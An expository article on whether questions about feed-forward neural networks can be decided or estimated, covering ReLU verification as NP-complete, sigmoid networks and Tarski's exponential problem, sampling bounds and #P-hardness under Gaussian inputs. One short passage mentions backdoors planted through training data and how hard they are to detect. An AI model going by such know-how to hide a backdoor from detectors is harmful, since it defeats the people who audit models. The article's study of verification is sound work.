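# Deciding and predicting what a neural network does when its input distribution is known

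## The questions, and what it means to decide or predict the answer

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. The standard kind is also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Even when all the weights are known, a computer can answer only some questions about how the network behaves. Other questions have algorithms that would take far too long to run, and for a few, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm exists. Whether a question can be answered depends largely on exactly what it asks and on what is known about the inputs. Much of the theory assumes i.i.d. Gaussian inputs, meaning that each input number is an independent draw from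 the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

### A network small enough to work by hand

In his lecture notes, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as f(Ax + b), where A holds the weights, b the biases and f is the activation. A network is a chain of such layers. Its width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of hidden layers, the ones before the output layer. The activation that matters most here is ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is then

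f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Take two inputs, two hidden units, no biases and one output:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0),  h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0),  f(x₁, x₂) = h₁ + h₂.

On the input (3, 1), the two units compute the sums 2 and −2. ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, and the output is 2. On (1, 3), the sums are −2 and 2, and the output is again 2. At most one unit is nonzero after ReLU, so the network computes |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between its inputs. This function is piecewise linear, with one linear formula on each side of the line x₁ = x₂.

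The function is easy to read off only because the weights are simple. Bollig gives a similar network with three hidden units that computes the larger of two numbers, alongside a network of the same shape with weights like 0.33 and 1.13. The second network's function can't be read off its weights, and trained networks look like the second one.

### Four questions about it

Whether the output ever exceeds 10 is a question about every possible input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) puts such questions in a standard form, with a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. In one example, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft must keep its score for "do nothing" below 1,500 whenever the intruding plane is at least 55,947 feet away and the two planes' speeds lie in certain ranges. A single input that violates the property, called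 a counterexample, refutes it. For the two-unit network, the input (11, 0) refutes "the output never exceeds 10".

With Gaussian inputs, x₁ − x₂ is Gaussian with variance 2, so the probability that its absolute value, and hence the output, exceeds 10 is about 1.5 in a trillion. The probability that it exceeds 1 is about 48%. The property is therefore false, but a random input will practically never violate it. Someone worried about an attacker who picks the inputs needs to know whether the output can exceed 10, while someone estimating a failure rate in ordinary use needs to know how probable that is.

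The third question is about the average output, which for this network is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Averages matter because training works by reducing an average, the expected loss. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that one can treat a loss function of the output as one more activation at the end of the network, so that estimating the expected loss means estimating an average output.

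The fourth question, asked before any network has been trained, is what function training will produce from a given architecture, some data and a procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Given a thousand example pairs with their distances, will training produce |x₁ − x₂|, or a function that agrees with it only near the examples?

### Decidable, undecidable and merely hard

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances, such as "given a network and a threshold, does some input push the output above the threshold?" The problem is decidable if one algorithm always stops and answers every instance correctly, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists, however much time and memory are available. Some problems are only semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm stops and reports "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no.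 For example, a computer searching for a counterexample by trying every pair of fractions will eventually find an input with output above 10 if there is one, but will never stop if there is none.

Bollig proves that a large class of questions about ReLU networks is decidable, so answering them doesn't require an endless search. The proof rewrites each unit as a short logical formula: either its sum z is at most 0 and its output is 0, or z is positive and its output is z. This turns the question into a statement about sums and fixed multiples of real numbers, and a known algorithm can decide any such statement. The threshold question can also be decided more directly, by trying every pattern of units being on or off. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so finding its largest output is routine. Two units have only four patterns (one of them, both on, cannot occur in the example),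 but three hundred units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

So a decidable problem can still be hopeless in practice, and complexity theory has labels for how hopeless:

- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.
- It is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any such problem.
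- It is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes.

Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any problem with one of these labels, and most computer scientists expect that there is none.

The labels describe the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast on every network, though there may be methods that are fast on most. An average-case result concerns most networks drawn from a stated distribution. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, stresses this distinction for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a network through its training data. A problem that is hard in the worst case may have plenty of easy instances. Conversely, a cryptographic proof that one particular construction hides its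 backdoor from every efficient detector does not establish how hard the worst case is. Guarantees can also be worst-case or average-case. Wu and colleagues bound the error of their method on average over randomly drawn weights, so its error on an individual network could still be large.

### Why the halting problem does not settle the matter

The most famous undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Henry Rice extended the result in 1951 to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem is that every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a property extensional if it depends only on the function that the program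 computes, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

To prove this, suppose a checker could recognise every program that squares its input. For any program P and input i, we can write a new program that runs P on i, discards the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when P stops on i. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

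Rice's theorem does not make "the output never exceeds 10" undecidable for neural networks, even though the property is extensional and nontrivial. The proof of the theorem needs a program that "first runs P on i", and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot contain an arbitrary program P. Albarghouthi explains under the heading "Where are the Loops?" that the network's graph has no cycles, so the number of operations is known before the computation starts, and the computation always stops. According to Dantsin and Wolpert, Rice's theorem covers a model of computation only if its devices can compute everything a general-purpose computer can, including functions that have no value on some inputs because the computation never ends. Feed-forward networks do not meet this requirement, because they always stop.

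Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that works for all programs, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. Someone may still be able to prove the property for the one program they care about.

Undecidability can still arise from other sources, including real-number arithmetic. ReLU networks need only sums and fixed multiples, and Alfred Tarski showed that real arithmetic is decidable even with products of unknowns. But the sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its relative tanh use the exponential function, and Tarski's question of whether real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable had been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with these activations is decidable if and only if that arithmetic is. Adding the sine function makes real arithmetic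 undecidable, because sine's evenly spaced zeros let a formula pick out the whole numbers, and no algorithm solves all polynomial equations in whole numbers.

*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) studies whether, for a given architecture, data set and error threshold, any weights bring the error below the threshold. This is decidable with ReLU, equivalent to Tarski's open question with sigmoid, and undecidable with sine. Wurm explains that unknown weights are harder than unknown inputs because an unknown weight multiplies another unknown, whereas a known weight multiplies an unknown input by a constant. Showing that good weights exist does not answer the fourth question, because a training procedure may never reach them.

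The last route is to feed outputs back as inputs with no limit on the number of steps. The step "first runs P" then becomes possible again, and Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem for an idealised recurrent network of this kind.

### Three things that can be random

Claims about what a network does "on average" or "typically" are easy to misread, because the randomness can come from the inputs, the weights or the training run. The second and third questions assume random inputs. The weights are usually random before training, when software draws each one from a distribution such as the normal with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width. Training adds more randomness, because stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, estimates the loss at each step from a small random sample of examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different functions.

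Wu and colleagues borrow two terms from statistical physics to distinguish two of the averages. A quenched average is taken over inputs with the weights fixed, while an annealed average, common in deep learning theory, is taken over the choice of weights. The two can be very different. For the two-unit network with its weights fixed, the average output over Gaussian inputs is 1.13. If we instead fix the input at (3, 1) and draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, each output weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average output is exactly 0. The same is true for any other input. This annealed average describes a population of networks, so it doesn't help someone who has one particular network to check.

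### Sampling and its error

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to draw N random inputs, run each through the network, and count how often the event occurs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a bad estimate. If the draws are independent, the observed frequency misses the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

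N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 18,400 samples, enough for an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence. *MCPA* (2019) uses this formula to analyse ordinary programs, and *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) uses it to set the number of simulations when checking probabilistic systems.

Sampling is a strong baseline because the formula for N does not depend on the number of inputs, the width or the depth. A large network therefore needs no more samples than a small one, although each sample takes more compute. Cutting the risk of error from 5% to one in a million takes only about four times as many samples, but each further decimal place of precision multiplies N by a hundred. When sampling is used to estimate an average output, the typical error likewise shrinks like 1/√N. Wu and colleagues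 use sampling as the baseline for methods that calculate the average from the weights without running any samples.

Sampling is unreliable for rare events. An event with probability 1/N has about a 37% chance of not appearing in N samples, and one ten times rarer has about a 90% chance. If 18,400 samples show no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/18,400, or roughly 1 in 6,100. The two-unit network's output exceeds 10 with probability 1.5 in a trillion, so we would need about two trillion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

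Some of the difficulty with small probabilities comes from Hoeffding's bound rather than from sampling itself. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives the example of showing that an error rate is below 0.00052. Hoeffding's bound requires more than ten million samples, while the Chernoff bound needs fewer than 10,000 because it uses the fact that rare events vary little from sample to sample. However, no bound can replace observations of an event that never occurred in the sample.

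### Inputs that arrive in sequence

Hoeffding's inequality, as used here, requires independent draws, but real inputs often come as a stream in which each depends on the one before. For example, suppose a sensor is always either quiet or busy. At each step, a quiet sensor turns busy with probability 0.1, and a busy one turns quiet with probability 0.3. This is a Markov chain because the next state depends on the past only through the present state.

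Suppose the sensor starts quiet with probability 0.75 and busy with probability 0.25. At each step, 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 of the probability moves from quiet to busy and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 moves back, so the probabilities never change. A process whose statistics stay constant over time is stationary. From any other start, the gap to these probabilities shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 per step. A sensor that starts busy comes within 0.01 of them after nine steps, which is the chain's mixing time for a tolerance of 0.01.

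A stationary process is ergodic if the long-run average along a single run equals the average over all possible runs. The sensor process is ergodic, since any long recording shows the sensor busy a quarter of the time. Nikolov's *Random Walks and Markov Chains* describes two ways in which a chain can fail to lose its dependence on the starting state, and a two-state chain can show both. If a fair coin decides the first state and both switching probabilities are 0, the process is stationary, but each recording shows a sensor that is always busy or never busy. The average over all recordings is one half, so the process is not ergodic. If both switching probabilities are instead 1, the sensor alternates and every long recording shows it busy half the time, so the process is ergodic. But it never mixes, because the first state determines all the later ones.

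Slowly mixing chains are a more common problem. If both switching probabilities are 0.001, the process is ergodic and mixes, but a recording of 500 steps has about a 61% chance of never leaving its first state. Using N = 500 in Hoeffding's formula would treat the recording as 500 independent samples, although it provides roughly as much information as one.

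## Proofs about properties that must hold for every input

If a property must hold for every input, the input distribution doesn't matter. The standard method is to combine the network and the negation of the property into one logical formula, then search for values that satisfy it. Any such values are a counterexample. If none exist, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

### From a ReLU network to a formula

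Take the two-unit network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, and the claim that its output never exceeds 10 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Write z₁ and z₂ for the sums that the two units compute, h₁ and h₂ for their values after ReLU, and y for the output. A counterexample would have to meet all of these conditions at once:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10
- z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁
- (z₁ > 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)
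- (z₂ > 0 and h₂ = z₂) or (z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0)
- y = h₁ + h₂
- y > 10

Everything here is linear except the two "or"s, which give four cases to check. If only the first unit is on, then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 10 − 0 = 10. The same holds with the inputs swapped if only the second is on. The units can't both be on, since x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂. If both are off, the inputs are equal and y is 0. No case has a solution, so the claim is true. If the inputs could go up to 11, the first case would have the solution (11, 0).

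Each additional unit adds one equation and one "or". The number of cases is still finite, and linear programming can settle each one in polynomial time, so the question is decidable. Bollig requires the weights to be rational numbers, which gives every network a finite description and lets an algorithm calculate exactly.

Some properties also need phrases like "for every x there is a y". Bollig decides whether these hold by writing real numbers as infinite strings and using Büchi automata, finite-state machines that read such strings. The last step checks whether an automaton accepts at least one string, which takes time proportional to the automaton's size.

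Many properties that look more complicated than a threshold can be reduced to one. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, by Omri Isac and three co-authors, shows how to do this by building the property into the network. To check whether two outputs a and b can both be at least 0, we add a new output, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b). It is 0 if they both are and negative otherwise, so we only need to check whether it can reach 0. The number of extra units grows in proportion to the length of the property. Much the same approach can compare two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy. If we feed their outputs into the two-unit network above, its output exceeds 0 exactly where the two networks disagree.

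### Why the search can take exponential time

Isac and colleagues cite earlier proofs that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple properties. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that, whenever a counterexample exists, there is a short proof that it does. The proof is a list of which units are on, which is enough to recover a counterexample by linear programming.

We can show that the problem is NP-hard by turning satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. It remains NP-complete even if the formula is a list of clauses like "a or not b or c", all of which must hold. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it has the unit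 ReLU(b − a − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is violated, which happens only when b is true and a and c are false, and 0 otherwise.

Inputs like 0.5 don't correspond to true or false, so each input x also contributes a penalty, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of all the clause units and penalties. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs form a choice that satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm for checking whether the output is always above 0 would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 hidden units, all in one layer, so restricting the depth does not make the problem easy.

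The P versus NP question is whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. It still appeared to be open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) discussed what a solution by AI would put at risk.

But NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. The networks in the reduction have weights that encode a logic puzzle, and a network trained to recognise images need not resemble them. In practice, verification tools do much better than trying every pattern. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues wrote in *Verisig* (2018) that existing tools could already handle ReLU networks with several layers and a few hundred units in each.

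One reason is that limits on the inputs often determine in advance whether a unit is on. If x₁ lies between 3 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, the first unit of the example is always on and the second is always off. That leaves no cases to check separately, and the output lies between 1 and 3. This helps most when the input region is small, as it is when checking that tiny changes to an image don't alter its label.

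Verification is also easier when the network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane. Three hundred lines cut the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, so a layer of 300 units can produce at most that many on-off patterns. This limit does not apply to the satisfiability construction, because it has one input for every variable. Computing the probability of a violation is harder in general than deciding whether one exists.

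### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

A sigmoid unit can't be split into linear cases. Its output h on input z satisfies (eᶻ + 1)·h = eᶻ, so the formula for the network contains exponentials and products of unknowns. Ivanov and colleagues used this kind of translation to show that an algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentials would also decide questions about sigmoid networks. Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open.

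Isac and colleagues proved the converse, that an algorithm for verifying networks would solve Tarski's problem, provided it can handle a certain mix of activations. The idea is to rebuild exponential arithmetic from activation functions. Alongside sigmoid (σ) and tanh, they use a less common activation called NLReLU, which is τ(x) = ln(max(x, 0) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

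2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

τ(x) = ln(1 + x).

For x between 0 and 1, σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + τ(x) equals ln x. At x = 0.5, for example, it gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. A formula can express σ⁻¹(x) by requiring a number a with σ(a) = x, and it can express tanh⁻¹(x) the same way. For x above 1, τ(x − 1) equals ln x.

Once logarithms are available, products follow from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, with separate cases for zero and negative numbers. Exponentials follow because y = eˣ means the same as x = ln y.

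The remaining obstacle is that a verification question concerns only whether suitable numbers exist, while the statements in Tarski's problem can alternate between "for every" and "there is". Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every statement about real exponentials is equivalent to one that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues knew of no general method for finding the equivalent statement. They therefore work with the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), whose values stay between 1 and e. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that such a method exists for arithmetic with this function, and that deciding this arithmetic would be enough to decide arithmetic with the full exponential.

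The proof relies on NLReLU to recover the logarithm, so it establishes just one direction of the equivalence for networks with only sigmoid and tanh units. A solution to Tarski's problem would make these networks decidable, but they might be decidable without one.

### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

The main hope for a positive answer to Tarski's problem is Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory. Its form for real numbers concerns any n real numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is 0 only when every multiplier is 0. The conjecture is that among these n numbers and their n exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them, apart from trivial ones like 0 = 0.

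For the number 1, the conjecture implies that e is transcendental, meaning that e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Charles Hermite proved the transcendence of e in 1873. For the pair 1 and e, the conjecture implies that no nonzero polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients equals zero at (e, eᵉ).

Schanuel's conjecture is relevant to algorithms because recognising zero is difficult. A computer can confirm that a quantity is not zero by calculating enough digits, but no number of digits can confirm that it is exactly zero. Roughly, the conjecture implies that an expression built from exponentials is zero only if the ordinary rules of algebra and exponentials make it so. If the conjecture is true, an algorithm could alternate between calculating digits and searching for a proof from those rules that the expression is zero, and one of the two would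 eventually succeed.

*On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) describes a 1996 result by Macintyre and Wilkie. They showed that if the real form of Schanuel's conjecture holds, an algorithm can test whether any equation between polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials has a real solution, which is enough to decide the whole theory of the real exponential field. They also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker version of the conjecture, so Tarski's problem could have a positive answer even if the full conjecture is false.

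Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof that leads to a very simple algorithm. They start from a short list of axioms:

- The numbers obey the usual rules of arithmetic and order.
- Every nonempty set that a formula can define has a least upper bound, if it has an upper bound at all.
- The exponential function equals its own derivative and has the value 1 at 0.

If the real form of Schanuel's conjecture holds, every statement in the language can be proved or disproved from these axioms. The algorithm lists all possible proofs until it finds one for either the statement or its negation. Since the axioms are true of the real numbers, any answer it finds is correct whether or not the conjecture holds. We need the conjecture only to guarantee that the search always ends, and even then it could take too long to be practical.

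Schanuel's conjecture and Tarski's problem of whether real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable both still seem to be open. Their age alone is no longer much evidence of this, because AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. But *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes the decidability of real arithmetic with exponentials as a conjecture, and in November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture to prove the main theorem of *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

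### Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer

We don't need the conjecture if a sigmoid network has only one hidden layer. Ivanov and colleagues use the fact that the inputs then appear only inside exponentials. Suppose one unit computes σ(x/2) and another σ(3x/2). With t = e^(x/2), their outputs are t/(1 + t) and t³/(1 + t³). This substitution leaves only polynomial arithmetic, which Tarski's algorithm can decide.

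Their theorem requires e raised to each bias, and e raised to each (suitably scaled) limit on the inputs, to be rational. This is restrictive because e raised to any nonzero rational number is irrational, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover a network with a bias of 0.5.

The condition looks avoidable for networks with one hidden layer. If all the biases and limits are rational, the awkward constants are all powers of e^(1/q) for a single whole number q. This number is transcendental by Hermite's theorem, so a polynomial in it is zero only if all the coefficients are zero, which is easy to check. The argument fails for networks with a second hidden layer, because the first layer's outputs appear inside new exponentials, as in e^(t/(1 + t)).

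### Allowing a small error

Ivanov and colleagues point out that verification for sigmoid networks of any depth is δ-decidable, meaning that it becomes decidable if we relax all the constraints by a small rational number δ. For inputs in a bounded range, an algorithm can always conclude either that no input satisfies the original constraints or that some input satisfies the relaxed ones.

Suppose the claim is that a network's output stays below 0.9, the true maximum is 0.8995, and we relax only the threshold. With δ = 0.001, the algorithm may find an input whose output is at least 0.899, which doesn't settle the claim. With δ = 0.0001, it must report that there is no counterexample. If the true maximum were exactly 0.9, the result would be inconclusive for every δ. An engineer can usually accept this, since a system that comes so close to its limit probably needs changing anyway.

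Such an algorithm is possible because the sigmoid is never steeper than 1/4. Nearby inputs therefore have nearby outputs, so testing a fine enough grid of inputs bounds the output between the grid points. This makes the problem decidable when a tolerance is allowed, but a grid with ten values for each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Cleverer methods probably also take exponential time in the worst case, because finding a network's largest output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, according to a proof that Isac and colleagues cite.

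The running time also depends on the method. Ivanov and colleagues built a tool called Verisig, which uses the fact that the sigmoid solves the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Existing software for such equations can therefore bound the network's possible outputs layer by layer. The researchers compared Verisig with a method that approximates each sigmoid by linear pieces, using networks of increasing size that they had trained to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The piecewise-linear method was faster for small networks and for those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

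### Exact numbers and computer numbers

These results concern networks that calculate with exact real numbers. A physical computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible inputs. Verification is then decidable for any activation that the computer can evaluate, regardless of the answer to Tarski's problem, because an algorithm could in principle try every input.

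Verification remains hard at finite precision. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers, when the property can refer to individual bits. In the worst case this is probably harder than the exact version, which is only NP-complete. If the problem lists the input bit by bit, a counterexample is still short and quick to check, so the extra difficulty presumably comes from properties that use compact notation to describe very long strings of bits.

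A proof about the exact network may also fail to hold for the program that runs it. The exact sigmoid is always below 1, but σ(20) is within about two billionths of 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The program can therefore violate the property "the output is always below 1" even though the mathematical network satisfies it.

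## Proofs about probabilities when the inputs are Gaussian

Knowing that the inputs are Gaussian doesn't help to decide whether a violation exists. A ReLU network is continuous, so if its output exceeds 10 at one input, it also exceeds 10 in a small region around that input, and a Gaussian gives every such region a positive probability. So the probability of a violation is zero exactly when no violation exists, and deciding whether it is zero is the NP-hard problem of the previous section. The new question is how large the probability is when it isn't zero.

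### Adding up the regions

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are on. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern satisfy one linear inequality for each unit, so they form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat sides. Requiring the output to exceed a threshold adds one more inequality. The probability of exceeding the threshold is therefore the sum, over all patterns, of the probability that a Gaussian input lands in the corresponding polyhedron (the polyhedron's Gaussian volume).

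The output of the two-unit network that computes |x₁ − x₂| exceeds 1 in two polyhedra, x₁ − x₂ > 1 and x₂ − x₁ > 1. Each has a Gaussian volume of 0.24, and together they add up to the 48% from the first section.

Most polyhedra are harder to measure than these. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, simplify the integral by working with the sums that the hidden units compute before ReLU. For a fixed pattern these sums are linear in the inputs, so they are jointly Gaussian, and we only need the probability that each has the right sign. Statisticians call this an orthant probability. For two sums with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is

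1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Suppose the two units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃. Their correlation is 1/2, so the formula gives a probability of 1/3 that both are on. This is correct because both units are on exactly when x₁ is the largest of the three inputs, and each input is equally likely to be the largest. For four or more units there is no comparably simple formula, so software has to integrate numerically.

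Chaudhari and Moura also study the whole distribution of outputs. They draw each input from a Gaussian mixture, that is, from one of several Gaussians chosen at random. They show that the outputs then follow a mixture of truncated Gaussians, which are Gaussians cut off outside some region. In the two-unit network, for example, the output given x₁ > x₂ is a Gaussian with variance 2, cut off below 0.

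This result needs care when the network has more inputs than outputs. For example, when both units in ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) are on, the output is rarely close to 0, because both inputs would have to be close to 0. A mean-zero Gaussian truncated at 0, by contrast, is densest at 0. In general, the inputs within each region follow a truncated Gaussian, and the output is a linear function of them. Chaudhari and Moura's separate formula for the output density avoids the problem by integrating over the hidden sums together with the output.

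The main limit is the number of patterns. Chaudhari and Moura went through every pattern only for a network with three hidden layers of four units each, which has 4,096 candidates. The calculated probabilities closely matched estimates from a million random samples. A digit classifier with three layers of 16 units each has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ candidates, so they fixed the units that were nearly always on or off and listed only the patterns that remained. Their longest lists contained the patterns of 63% to 100% of the test images, depending on the digit, and their shortest only 1% to 16%.

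### Why exact calculation is #P-hard

A better way of organising the sum won't rescue the exact calculation in general, because the probability can encode the number of solutions to a logic puzzle. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b).

Five of the eight ways of assigning true or false to a, b and c satisfy it. To build a network whose output probability reveals this 5, we use the fact that each Gaussian input is positive with probability 1/2, so the signs of three inputs behave like three fair coin flips. A steep ramp turns each sign into a bit:

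bit(x) = ReLU(Kx) − ReLU(Kx − 1).

This is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is above 1/K. In between, it rises from 0 to 1. If a, b and c now stand for the bits of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the second hidden layer has one unit for each clause:

v₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b − c),  v₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

The unit v₁ equals 1 when all three bits are 0, which violates the first clause, and v₂ equals 1 when a and b are both 1, which violates the second. If we ignore inputs that land on a ramp, the output v₁ + v₂ is 1 for the sign patterns (−, −, −), (+, +, −) and (+, +, +), and 0 for the other five.

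With K = 1,000, each input lands on its ramp with probability below 0.0004. The probability that the output is at most 1/2 is therefore within 0.0012 of 5/8. Eight times this probability is between 4.99 and 5.01, which rounds to the count, 5.

The same construction works for a formula with n variables. If K = 4n·2ⁿ, the chance that any input lands on a ramp is below 0.1/2ⁿ, so an algorithm that calculates the probability to within 0.4/2ⁿ also determines the number of satisfying assignments. Writing down K takes only about n + log₂(4n) bits, so the network's description stays short. Calculating the probability to this precision is therefore #P-hard.

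Calculating a probability exactly can be #P-hard even without steep weights or multiple hidden layers. Suppose a network's output is the sum of one hidden layer of units like ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each of which is 0 exactly when x₁ ≤ x₂. The output is 0 only when all these comparisons hold. All n! orderings of n independent Gaussian inputs are equally likely, so the probability of a zero output is the number of orderings that satisfy the comparisons, divided by n!. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting these orderings is #P-complete. The inputs that give a zero output form a single convex polyhedron, so even one term of the sum over patterns can be #P-hard to calculate exactly.

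### What the published counting results cover

Most published results of this kind use non-Gaussian inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem of counting the inputs that violate a property and proves it #P-complete. The paper assumes a finite grid of equally weighted inputs. In its small example, the grid covers two input variables from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%) violate the property.

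Their proof also starts from a logic formula, but its inputs are already 0 or 1, so it doesn't need ramps or the previous section's penalties for fractional values.

A very narrow network can be just as hard. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study ReLU networks with one input and only three units per layer, but any number of layers. They encode n bits as one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. For two bits, the possible inputs are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Counting how many of the 2ⁿ inputs give output 0 is #P-complete. It is open whether counting remains hard in these narrow networks when the input can be any number between 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a Gaussian input, which equals one of these 2ⁿ points with probability 0.

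Without the limit on width, a single continuous input is enough to make averages hard to compute exactly. Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, considers the average squared output of a network whose one input is uniform between 0 and 1. Deciding whether this average reaches a threshold is as hard as comparing a threshold with a sum of exponentially many fractions, each easy to calculate.

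The proof uses a map that folds the interval [0, 1] in half, sending x to 2x below 1/2 and to 2 − 2x above it. Two ReLU units can compute one fold, and n folds produce 2ⁿ linear pieces. Checking whether the value is above 1/2 before each fold gives n independent fair coin flips from one uniform input. Having few inputs limits the number of linear regions in a network with one hidden layer, but this advantage can disappear as depth grows.

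### Additive error and relative error

Sampling can still easily estimate a probability to within 0.01. This is consistent with #P-hardness, because recovering the count requires an error below about 1/2ⁿ. For n = 50 variables, the sample size given by Hoeffding's formula for that error is more than 10³⁰.

In an experiment by Marzari and colleagues, an exact counter had not finished after 24 hours on a network with five inputs. Their approximate method took about three hours to place the violation rate between 92.4% and 96.2%, with 99% confidence. Plain sampling is a strong alternative here because, by Hoeffding's inequality, it needs only about 7,300 random inputs to give an interval of that width at the same confidence.

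When the probability is tiny, bounding the relative error is much harder than bounding the additive error. An estimate within a factor of two has to distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from 10⁻³², although both are 0 to within any ordinary additive tolerance. The ramp construction shows that computing such an estimate is NP-hard. The probability of an output of at most 1/2 is at least 0.9/2ⁿ if the formula has a solution and below 0.1/2ⁿ if it has none, so an estimate within a factor of two would decide satisfiability. Making the ramps steeper extends the argument to any fixed factor, and the argument would also apply to randomised algorithms.

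The problem is hard because there are exponentially many regions, and almost all of them may contribute nothing. A single convex region is much easier to approximate. *Uniqueness of Gibbs Measures for Continuous Hardcore Models* (2017) notes that computing the exact ordinary volume of a convex polytope is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can approximate it to any chosen relative error in polynomial time. Such algorithms take random walks through a series of nested or gradually changing distributions, so they don't rely on direct samples landing in a very small region. Similar methods work for Gaussian volumes.

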